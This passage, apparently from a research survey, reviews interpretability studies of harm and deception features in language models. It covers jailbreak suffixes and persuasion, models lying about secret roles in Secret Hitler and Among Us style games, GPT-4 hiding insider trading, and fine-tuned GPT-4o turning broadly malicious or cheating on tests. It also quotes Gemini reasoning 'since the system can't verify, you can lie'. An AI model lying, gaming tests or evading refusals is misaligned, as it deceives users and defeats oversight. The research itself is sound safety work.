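| Question about strangling options refused | No | Yes | No |
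| Drug recipe requested and supplied | Yes | No | Yes |
| Insecure code written in answer to an ordinary request | No | No | Yes |

Claude's general harm feature probably tracks harmful content, because it fires on texts that contain no refusals. But the methamphetamine question is an example of the first row only, and one row is not enough to distinguish a feature for harmful requests from one for refusals.

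The study by Zhao and colleagues covers the first three rows, and its results for the third are the most useful for judging an alarm. The researchers trained a model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. It began to accept other harmful requests too, but its activity at the end of those requests stayed about as close to the harmful group as before. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) that used nonsense suffixes or role-play templates generally weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful. A strong harm signal can therefore precede either a refusal or a compliant answer. Rewriting a request in persuasive language, however, sometimes made the model represent it as harmless.

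These results don't isolate harmful output. Zhao and colleagues took both measurements before the model wrote its first word, and in their data the model could produce harm only by accepting a harmful request. Finding a feature for producing harm would require the case in the fourth row, where the request gives no sign that the output will be harmful.

It is also unclear how well a single harm representation covers different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of several kinds of harm and tested them on Qwen2 with requests from one category, which covered hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting that category's own direction made the model answer "No" to the question about harm every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in only 32% of cases, and subtracting the average of all the directions did so in 52%.

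Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1, one for each kind of harm, and found that in nearly every layer a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. However, they compared every kind of harm with the same ten ordinary prompts, so the shared direction may partly reflect whatever sets those prompts apart.

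In a collection of web text, the highest-scoring words for the employment scams probe in one layer included "warned", "culprit" and "say", and those for the weapons probe included "spokesman" and "security". These words are typical of news reports about a harm, and a scammer would be unlikely to write "culprit". Other high scorers, such as "the" and "Halifax", look like noise. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may respond to the contexts in which harm comes up rather than to harm itself.

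The researchers also removed the shared direction from Llama. The share of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts went from 89% to 91%, whereas it should have fallen if the model's refusals depended on that direction. New probes could still recognise each kind of harm after the original probe's direction for it was removed, so the model probably holds the same information elsewhere. Setting one harm feature to zero may likewise leave a model's refusals intact.

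### Detecting dangerous biology prompts

Training a classifier on all the harm features at once makes it possible to use them without deciding what each one means. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they presented as preliminary work. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, using either SAE features or the model's activity directly. The training prompts were synthetic, and the tests included further synthetic sets and one called "human".

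The classifiers labeled the user's request, not the model's response, so even a perfect score would not show that a feature tracks the model's own conduct. How well they test the difference between mentioning a harmful act and asking for help with it depends on the harmless prompts. The one that Bricken and colleagues print is a biology student's question about the long-term complications of pneumonia. It concerns disease but not weapons, so it is fairly easy to tell apart from an attack plan. A historian's question about how a state once produced anthrax would be harder to tell apart. The published examples don't show whether the harmless set included prompts like that.

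A simplified decision tree from the same work shows why such examples matter. Its three features fired on dangerous pathogens, how to turn something into an aerosol, and how to keep a pathogen viable. A scientist developing a nasal-spray vaccine from a live virus could set off all three.

For each feature, the classifiers used either its activity at the last token or its highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Using the highest activity worked better on the synthetic prompts, but using the last token worked better on the "human" set. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the highest-activity method overfitted, since it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features. That method also counts a passing reference to a pathogen as much as a whole prompt about one.

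The two versions had similar accuracy overall, but the features did better when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages and encodings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.96 and the raw activity 0.90. The features also revealed a flaw in the synthetic data. One feature fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings, and the classifier treated it as a sign that a prompt was harmless, because such prompts were usually harmless in that data. Bricken and colleagues added three formatting requests, one at a time, to each of 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless, because they had partly learned incidental traits of the harmless examples.

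Zhao and colleagues built a simpler detector, Latent Guard, in 2025. It checks whether the model's internal state at the end of the message is closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. It also correctly passed 92% of the harmless requests that Qwen2 had refused, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3.

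The detector did much worse on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where the Qwen2 version recognised only 40% of the hateful texts until the researchers added examples from the dataset. It gave an antisemitic passage about capitalism one of its lowest harm scores among the hateful texts. Zhao and colleagues note that most of these texts are not clear instructions, unlike the examples used to build the detector. The detector may therefore measure whether a request would be harmful to carry out more than whether a text is harmful.

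### Slurs that people use, report and condemn

Systems that moderate online comments face the same problem with only the text to go on. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a contrast set in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi written in Roman script. In 72 pairs of sentences, one sentence used a slur for a woman and the other contained the same slur but objected to it. The researchers hid the slur so that the classifiers had to rely on the rest of the sentence, and they counted a pair as correct only if the classifier labelled both sentences correctly.

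The best of five simple classifiers got about 93% of the sentences right but only 82% of the pairs. It missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences and flagged none of the sentences that objected to the slur. Critics of moderation usually worry about the opposite error. But on the full test of 416 sentences, which also included misogyny without slurs and harmless remarks about women, the best classifier wrongly flagged about a third of the sentences that objected to a slur. The kind of error evidently depended on what else was in the data.

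The pairs also don't separate use from mention as cleanly as the title suggests. Yadav and Bhardwaj's main example of use translates as "She was called [SLUR]", which could equally be a witness's report of what someone else said. A large language model that labelled the whole test marked two slur templates as borderline for this reason. It still got every label right, but it had helped write the test, and Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an upper limit.

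In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two recent language models built for moderation, and each had to rank harmful messages above harmless ones that looked similar. They did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but were close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman script.

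Sabadin and colleagues also cite HateCheck, a 2021 test suite. Four moderation models correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of sentences in which people used a slur for their own group with pride or affection, but they almost never flagged harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few friendly slurs. If so, models that seem to distinguish use from mention may just be familiar with particular words.

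Sometimes the wording of a message doesn't show whether it is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a 13-year-old being told, "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send this as part of grooming, and an older sister might send it while planning a surprise present. As with "I ran the tests and they all passed", the difference depends on who is speaking and what came before. A language model that reads the whole conversation could in principle represent that difference, and an SAE might find a feature for it. Testing such a feature would require many such matched pairs, and Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset that contains them for grooming, coercion or scams.

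## Lies told in a game while features labelled "deception" stayed silent

Known lies are easier to obtain in a game that gives a player a secret role, because the role determines which answers about it are false. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues (2025) used such a game to get 38 language models to lie. They then examined SAE features with labels like "deception" in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, two models with public weights. They conclude that features chosen by their labels neither detected nor controlled the lying, though they call the results preliminary. *The Secret Agenda* was later listed among the talks for AAAI 2026, a large AI conference.

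### A secret role and a direct question

The game resembles the board game Secret Hitler. In the main version, three Liberals try to keep the Fascist Leader from becoming president for ten rounds, while the Leader and one ally try to win the election. The model plays a single turn. Its prompt contains the rules and an invented transcript of the first five rounds, in which the model is the Fascist Leader. In the sixth round, three players nominate it for president, and two players ask it whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. One of them adds that lying is illegal. The model then writes its speech, which the researchers counted as deceptive if it misstated the model's faction.

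Each of the 38 models played 2 to 30 trials, and all of them lied at least once. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied every time, and Grok 3 lied in two trials out of ten. Two trials are too few to estimate well how often a model lies, since a model that lied 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of lying in both ($0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). The researchers also lost the records of some trials when a free chat service closed. But a test of deception features needs definite lies more than an exact rate, and the game provides them.

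The game also provides some evidence of what the models represented. When Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, it was unclear whether the model represented the truth at the time. In the game, the truth is in the prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it was the Fascist Leader, then continued, "since the system can't verify, you can lie".

The prompt strongly encourages lying. It opens with an order to play "ruthlessly to win", and the model is also told in the rules that nobody enforces the ban on lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they therefore cannot make claims about spontaneous deception.

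In another version, the factions were called Truthers and Liars. Qwen2.5-72B, playing the leader of the Truthers, falsely told the other players, "I am a Liar". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing for the Liars, truthfully said that it was aligned with them. A feature that responds to words about lying could fire on both answers, although only the first is a lie.

### The features that stayed silent

The researchers examined Google's Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model family. They searched the labels of an SAE with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". The table gives the results for five features. The last column is only a guess, based on each label's wording, about the kind of text behind the label.

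| Label | During lies in the game | Text that the label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent | Stories and plot summaries in which someone discovers a betrayal |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent | Fact-checks and reports that accuse politicians of lying |
| Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent | Warnings and advice about manipulative people |
| Misinformation in news | Mostly silent | Commentary on false stories |
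| Secrecy in relationships | Active | Fiction or advice columns about people who keep things from each other |

The labels of the four silent features describe deception as an observer would, like the words that GPT-2's deception feature promotes. A speech that says "I am a Liberal" and promises open government contains none of this vocabulary. If the features learned to detect commentary on deception, they would not activate on such a speech.

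The prompt complicates this explanation because it contains a lot of commentary on deception. The rules discuss lying in speeches, and the other players accuse each other of hidden agendas. A feature for such commentary should fire there, even if it goes silent once the model starts its speech, and perhaps it did. An appendix to *The Secret Agenda* describes the features for betrayal, political lies and secrecy as "consistently flagged", which seems to contradict the main result for the first two. The phrase might mean that they fired on the prompt, or only that the keyword search kept finding them. Each feature's strength at every token, from the rules to the end of the speech, would show which is right. A feature that stayed silent even on the rules would be narrower than its label, whether the label refers to mentioning deception or performing it.

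The secrecy feature that was active is no better evidence of a lie detector. According to the prompt, each player is "secretly aligned" with a faction and all roles are hidden, so the feature might fire just as strongly for an honest player. Changing the model's role to Liberal would test this, because "I am a Liberal" would then be true and the rest of the prompt could stay almost the same.

Data of roughly this kind now exist for a different game. In Among Us, hidden Impostors try to kill the other players, the Crewmates, who try to identify them and vote them out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version for language models in their paper *Among Us*. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes 6,464 statements from such games, sorted by the player's role and by whether the statement was false given what the player knew. A feature for the role should fire on both true and false Impostor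 statements, while a feature for lying should fire on false statements from either side. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 Crewmate lies by instructing the model to assert a particular falsehood. Those lies may differ in wording from lies Impostors tell for their own advantage.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran the Gemma SAE on published messages from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers. The deception features again did not fire. But GPT-4 wrote those messages, and Gemma only read them, as it would a quoted lie (3). The result suggests that the features miss some lies told by others, but it doesn't show what they do when Gemma itself lies.

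### Deception labels that did carry a signal

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso provide the closest independent comparison, and their results are more mixed. They used SAE features for Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose SAE DeLeeuw and colleagues also used. They selected features that distinguished answers given under the instruction "Pretend you're honest" from answers given under "Pretend you're dishonest", then tested whether these features also distinguished Impostors from Crewmates. They measured this with AUROC, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a score below 0.5 means that the feature tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order.

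| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Four of the ten features in their list, all with labels about honesty or helpful information, scored exactly 0.5. A feature that never fired would get the same score.

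The last score in the table, for the "contexts involving deception" feature, is the most relevant to the difference between mentioning deception and enacting it. The feature tended to be more active for Crewmates, the players who mostly tell the truth, so an alarm built on it would tend to flag them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond when someone is analysing deception rather than carrying it out. This would make sense, since Crewmates spend much of the game working out who is lying.

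The score for the "acts of deception" feature measures the player's role, not whether the player lied, so it isn't clear evidence against the Gemma result. The prompts give Impostors and Crewmates different jobs, and much of what an Impostor does, such as moving around the ship, isn't speech. The feature may therefore be responding to the Impostor role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso warn that their detectors might work for uninteresting reasons like this.

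A test with actual lies gives firmer evidence that features with deception labels can be informative together. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit", and trained a classifier on them to recognise deceptive responses. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.903. But it learned from thousands of labelled responses and could give each feature any weight, including a negative one. The same number of randomly chosen features might also have done well, so the result doesn't show that the labels identified the right features.

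A classifier trained on the model's raw activity did much better, at 0.993, and kept its advantage with only 300 training examples. The selected features therefore lacked some information about lying, though features with other labels might have contained it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares how well deception can be detected from the raw activity of Gemma 2 27B and from its SAE features. In most tests, the SAE features did about as well or slightly worse, so the SAE kept most of the relevant information, at least in that model and layer.

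These results make it unlikely that the features DeLeeuw and colleagues were looking for are missing from SAEs. More plausibly, the information is spread over many features, most of which don't have a label about deception. In that case, four "deception" features could stay silent even though the SAE as a whole registers the lie.

### Turning deception features up and down

For the steering experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and a snails-and-slugs version of the game that avoids political ideology. They tried over 100 features, hand-picked for labels about deception, lying, scheming, hidden agendas, identity and reporting. Goodfire's software sets a feature's strength on a scale from −1 (completely suppressed) to +1 (maximised).

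When steered, Llama mostly kept lying or stopped making sense. It lied with the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at both −1 and +1. With a feature for "deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied openly at −1 and became incoherent at +1. Steering with identity features often reduced its speech to repeated fragments such as "I am" and "Who is". In some cases only the wording of the lie changed, so the researchers suggested that the features affect how the model expresses deception rather than whether it deceives.

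As a check on the method, they also steered a feature for bananas, which did control how much the model talked about bananas, so the software works on at least some features. But a model can take up or drop a topic by changing a few words, whereas its decision to lie about its faction depends on its role, its goal and the question it has to answer. The settings that worked for bananas may not be strong enough, or in the right place, to change that decision.

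Turning a feature down might also have no effect because the feature is already silent, so setting it to zero changes nothing. If Llama's deception features were as quiet during its lies as Gemma's, and suppression sets them to zero, then suppression could not have had any effect. The result would confirm that these features don't drive the lie, but it would add no evidence beyond the observation that they were silent.

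Turning features up has the opposite problem. Llama 3.3 70B belonged to a group of models that lied in 90% to 100% of trials, which left almost no room for an increase. The informative test is to turn up a feature where the model would otherwise be honest. DeLeeuw and colleagues found one feature that could induce lying in this way, although its label, "People falling for deception or trickery", describes the victims of deception.

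They report two other exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the speech much less coherent. Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Nobody looking for a way to make a model honest would have chosen that feature from its label. The feature may also have produced the confessions by pushing the model towards the genre of official apologies, in which people admit things.

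The damage to coherence makes all these results harder to interpret, because no one can tell from an incoherent speech whether the model lost its ability to lie or its ability to write. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that a feature for strategic lying might be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing it would also break the game.

### The wrong layer or too little force

Goodfire's SAE reads layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers, which may be too late to change whether the model lies. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered the same model with a single direction for honesty. To find it, they used 50 scenarios in which an assistant had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each scenario twice, once when instructed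 to report truthfully and once when instructed to deflect. They took the direction from a classifier trained to tell the two sets of answers apart.

Steering with this direction worked best at around layer 26. It made the model substantially more honest under instructions to deflect, and in Among Us it reduced Impostors' share of wins from 51% to 5% in one set-up and to 20% in another. A lower win rate is only indirect evidence of honesty, since a confused Impostor also loses. Still, the study suggests that steering can move Llama 3.3 70B away from deception, and that steering with Goodfire's features failed at least partly because of the choice of features, layer or strength.

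Using the wrong layer would explain the failed steering better than it would explain the silent features. A late layer can still contain a record of a decision the model made earlier, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found features in Goodfire's SAE that distinguished Impostors from Crewmates. But when they steered with the best of these features, small amounts left the Impostors playing normally and larger amounts made the model hallucinate. They had chosen the features by their response to honest and dishonest instructions instead of by a keyword search, so a bad label alone can't explain the failure. Steering deception features can have an effect, since other researchers used it to change what Llama 3.3 70B says about its own experience.

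One could choose features by their effects instead of their labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) does this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one part of a network from its input. The researchers gave a model a secret key and looked for features that, when steered, made it switch between revealing the key and hiding it. They found 112. The search could not find silent features, because it steered each feature by adding or subtracting five times its current strength, which is zero for a silent feature.

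It is still hard to justify calling these 112 features deception features, because the study counted every response that did not reveal the key as deceptive, including open refusals, which are not lies. Some of the features may represent confidentiality or refusal, and others may have changed a borderline response for unrelated reasons. Choosing features by their effect avoids relying on labels, but it makes the definition of the behaviour more important.

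### The insider-trading analysis

In the other half of *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues set the labels aside and looked for patterns across all the features. They used 149 prompts in which a model had an opportunity to trade on inside information. They compared the features active in "deceptive" and "compliant" responses using heatmaps and t-SNE, a method that plots similar items close together. The two groups separated, and they concluded that unlabelled features give useful information about risk where labelled ones fail.

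But they sorted the responses by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied. Although insider trading often leads to lying, a model can do either without the other. A model that made the illegal trade and freely admitted it would count as deceptive, while one that declined the trade and gave a false reason would count as compliant.

The features that best distinguished the groups concerned quantity fields, securities regulation and trade code, and none of these points to concealment. The format of the responses would roughly explain them. An order to buy shares has to state how many, and it may include a line of code to execute the trade, while a refusal is more likely to mention securities law. A simple search for words and formatting might therefore have separated the same responses.

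The responses came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but the feature labels belonged to an SAE for the version with 8 billion. SAEs trained on different models do not share a numbering of features, so at best the labels describe how the smaller model read text written by the larger one, which would again be a test of reading.

The study also can't show that unlabelled features work better than labelled ones, because its two halves differ in too many ways. In the game, the researchers checked individual features against lies, while in the trading test they looked at many features together and compared trades with refusals. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors* did detect lies using labelled features together, so the advantage may come from combining features rather than from ignoring their labels.

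A better version of the trading test would use only responses in which the model makes the trade. In half, the model would disclose the inside tip in its report to the manager, and in the other half it would invent a different reason for the trade. Both groups would then contain a quantity and a trade order, so the remaining differences would be more likely to concern the lie.

### A lie that the rules allow

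In the Secret Agenda game, the model may also represent its false speech as a legitimate move. Players of such games expect each other to bluff, and few people would call a good bluff dishonest. The rules forbid lying, but the prompt describes this rule as a formality and tells the model that only winning matters. The other players are also just lines in an invented transcript, so nobody is misled.

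The transcript also gives the model a character to continue. In earlier rounds, it promised "impartial leadership" and complained about baseless suspicion, so its final speech is close to both a lie in fiction (4) and a lie told by the model (8). If a deception feature responds to breaches of trust, it might stay inactive here and still fire when a model lies to a user about its work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning counts somewhat against this, because the model called its planned answer a lie. But a model can use the word and still treat the lie as part of the game, as a human player might. Gemini's reasoning also doesn't show how Gemma 2 represented its own speech.

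Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, in which an assistant conceals its own mistake from a user, could help separate the two possibilities. One could run Gemma on such a scenario and on the game, with an honest answer as a control in each case, and compare the same features at the moment of the false statement. If the features fired only when the assistant misled the user, their silence in the game would reflect how the model understood the game. If they fired in neither case, the labels would be the more likely problem.

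## A feature for villains' speech that changed GPT-4o's conduct

DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features by their labels and found that most were inactive while a model lied. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started with the model's behavior instead. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they made GPT-4o, one of the company's main chat models at the time, behave badly, looked for the features whose activity had risen, and then read the text that activated them. The most influential feature responded to quotations from unpleasant people and fictional villains. These quotations are all mentions, yet the feature affected how GPT-4o itself behaved.

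### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

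Wang and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote the questions and both the correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers made the model misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

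To measure misalignment, the researchers gave each model 44 prompts, and a second model counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. By the paper's percentages, 27 of the prompts concern health, unethical advice, dangerous activities or vulnerable users. A bad answer to one of these could hurt the person who asked, so giving it is itself a harmful act. Other prompts ask for opinions, or what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a malicious answer to those only describes harm.

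### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on text like that from which GPT-4o had first learned to predict words. They then ran it on the chat model before and after fine-tuning, using the 44 prompts, and calculated how much each feature's average strength had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

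This is a form of model diffing, the search for interpretable differences between two versions of a model. It removes much of the difficulty with mentions, because a feature that fires when a prompt is about crime will fire in both versions, and most of its activity cancels out. The method also allows the averages to include the models' answers. In that case the cancellation is incomplete, because a misaligned model's answers contain more criminal content.

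A feature's activation can rise without affecting the model's behavior, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They varied the strength for the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and accepted only settings at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features. Four of them concern sarcasm or satire, and others concern fan fiction, understatement and scathing reviews. None has "deception" in its label, so searching the labels for that word would have missed all ten.

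### What activates the toxic persona feature

The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment is number 10, which ranked tenth by increase in activity. Its strongest examples on web pages include a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about the places they had attacked, and an article about an award for sexist remarks. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds Harry Potter fan fiction in which a character plots to trap Harry into marriage. In the earlier terms, these are quotations (3) and fiction (4).

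In conversations with chatbots, the feature responds most strongly to requests for offensive text and to jailbreaks. One such prompt casts the model as a career counsellor who disregards ethics and the law. The researchers tested whether the feature tracks jailbreaks that assign the model a character rather than those that, say, present a harmful request as historical research. Its peak strength distinguished character-based jailbreaks from the other kind with an AUROC of 0.93, and from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. They therefore named it the "toxic persona" feature.

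### Raising and lowering the feature

Raising the feature's activation in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, the steered model's answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. On its own, this result would have the same weakness as the 2024 experiments on Claude, because the steered model may just be writing in a villain's voice.

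The researchers also lowered the feature in the fine-tuned models, which misbehaved without steering, and the models' answers became less harmful. According to OpenAI, this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. This is much better evidence that the feature contributes to what a model does without steering. However, subtracting a fixed amount of the feature's direction is not the same as setting the feature to zero. The subtraction can overshoot, which might push the model towards unusually mild behaviour instead of only removing the feature's influence.

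A further experiment suggests why fine-tuning activates the feature. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the example answers. Raising the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o reduced the loss on every set of incorrect advice and increased it on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can therefore reduce the loss by activating this feature, which also makes other kinds of bad behaviour more likely.

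A feature whose strongest examples come from fiction and quotations may still influence the model's own conduct. A reader who saw only the wartime transcript and the fan fiction might have dismissed feature 10 as a detector of nasty dialogue. Assuming that such a feature does influence conduct would be just as unsafe, as Gemma's mostly inactive betrayal feature shows.

A smaller experiment in the same paper concerns deception directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests, for instance by skipping them. The resulting model scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but it more often gave confident answers to questions it couldn't answer without tools it didn't have. This behavior is close to falsely claiming "I ran the tests and they all passed".

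The researchers compared features and found one that fires strongly on conversations in which one character lies to or deceives another. Raising it in the original GPT-4o increased these unfounded answers more than raising any other tested feature except one, whereas raising the toxic persona feature did not increase them. This is the paper's best evidence that a feature for other people's lies can affect a model's own honesty. However, a confident answer without any basis may be a hallucination (an error that the model doesn't represent as false) rather than a lie. The researchers also don't report the effect of lowering this feature in the model that had learned to cheat.

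### Recognising a misaligned model and reversing the change

The rise in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of fine-tuned models. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the feature's activity had already increased substantially, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on tests, which also scored 0%. Where the score was zero, the feature can hardly have been reacting to villainous answers, because the grader found none.

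This makes the feature useful for checking whether a round of fine-tuning has gone wrong. It can't reliably identify a single harmful answer, because it was more active even in models whose answers were harmless, and text that only mentions a harmful act would presumably activate it too.

Further training quickly reversed the misalignment. After the researchers trained the model fine-tuned on insecure code on secure code for 35 small steps, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The reported amounts of data differ slightly. The paper's main text gives 120 examples and one of its tables gives 200, while OpenAI gives 30 steps and 120 examples. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after 35 steps.

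The model did not return completely to its earlier state, though. After the training on health advice, the toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original GPT-4o, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The health advice seems to have suppressed the spread of bad behaviour more than it suppressed the insecure coding the model was first trained on.

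### The hypothesis that models draw on characters

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including malicious ones, from its first training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. In this account, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users.

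On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who hides a flaw in a customer's program is more likely than other people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asks for insecure code, the same answer is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on such requests don't become broadly misaligned. The code is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

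OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning also support the hypothesis. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it has no examples of bad behaviour to copy. After training with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, versions of the reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned. In their written reasoning, they sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" or used names that users had invented for jailbreaks, such as "AntiGPT", which they could not have learned from the scores.

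The evidence is less clear in other models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, trained on insecure code with versions trained on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. However, such low rates are hard to measure, and the two kinds of code differed in the expected direction in their initial effect on the model's preferences. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

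### Villains in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of OpenAI's work on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they took the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most after fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice. They selected candidates by searching the labels for subjects such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm.

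About a fifth of these candidates could make an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B for jailbreaks that ask for an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Lowering individual features also brought some misaligned models close to their original behaviour.

As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with randomly chosen features that had also risen. At their best settings, these features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. Labels about bad behaviour were therefore informative, even though most features with such labels did not cause misalignment. It probably helped that the researchers read the labels only after narrowing the search to features that had changed.

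Some of the most effective features for restoring good behaviour were unrelated to villains. Raising a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25% in the model trained on bad medical advice. This is a reason to interpret OpenAI's lowering experiment cautiously, because steering a model towards a mild manner can suppress misbehaviour whether or not the steered feature caused it.

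Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents to learn where such features come from. The documents that most activated the features behind misalignment included many fictional villains, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. They then fine-tuned three models on such documents, each paired with a suitable question. No model became misaligned while staying coherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

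The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random documents instead, 4.0% of its answers were misaligned. One interpretation the researchers offer is that the model already learned the villain character in earlier training, and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role. Reading more stories about villains would not do that, because someone else is speaking in those stories.

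This would fit the difference between mention and enactment well, but the experiment changed the wording along with the speaker. The new answers were in a language model's prose, which may be why they were effective. In a related result from Wang and colleagues, wrong answers that people had written to real questions did not activate the toxic persona feature or cause the usual kind of misalignment, even though they were in the right format. But most of those answers were presumably honest mistakes, so they might not suggest a malicious speaker.

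### An intention, a style or a character

A feature that fires on villains' speech and makes a model behave worse could represent a way of talking. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) found evidence for this in later work at OpenAI, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They compared a model's misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts, and used attribution to find the features that most favoured the misaligned ones. They did the same for another model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

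The same feature came first in both searches. Raising it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. But its strongest examples are long political arguments, the tokens it promotes include "outrage" and "screaming", and the researchers call it "provocative". Flattering users and urging them to commit crimes need not reflect the same aims, although both may involve exaggeration. An extreme tone might therefore explain part of what looks like a malicious character.

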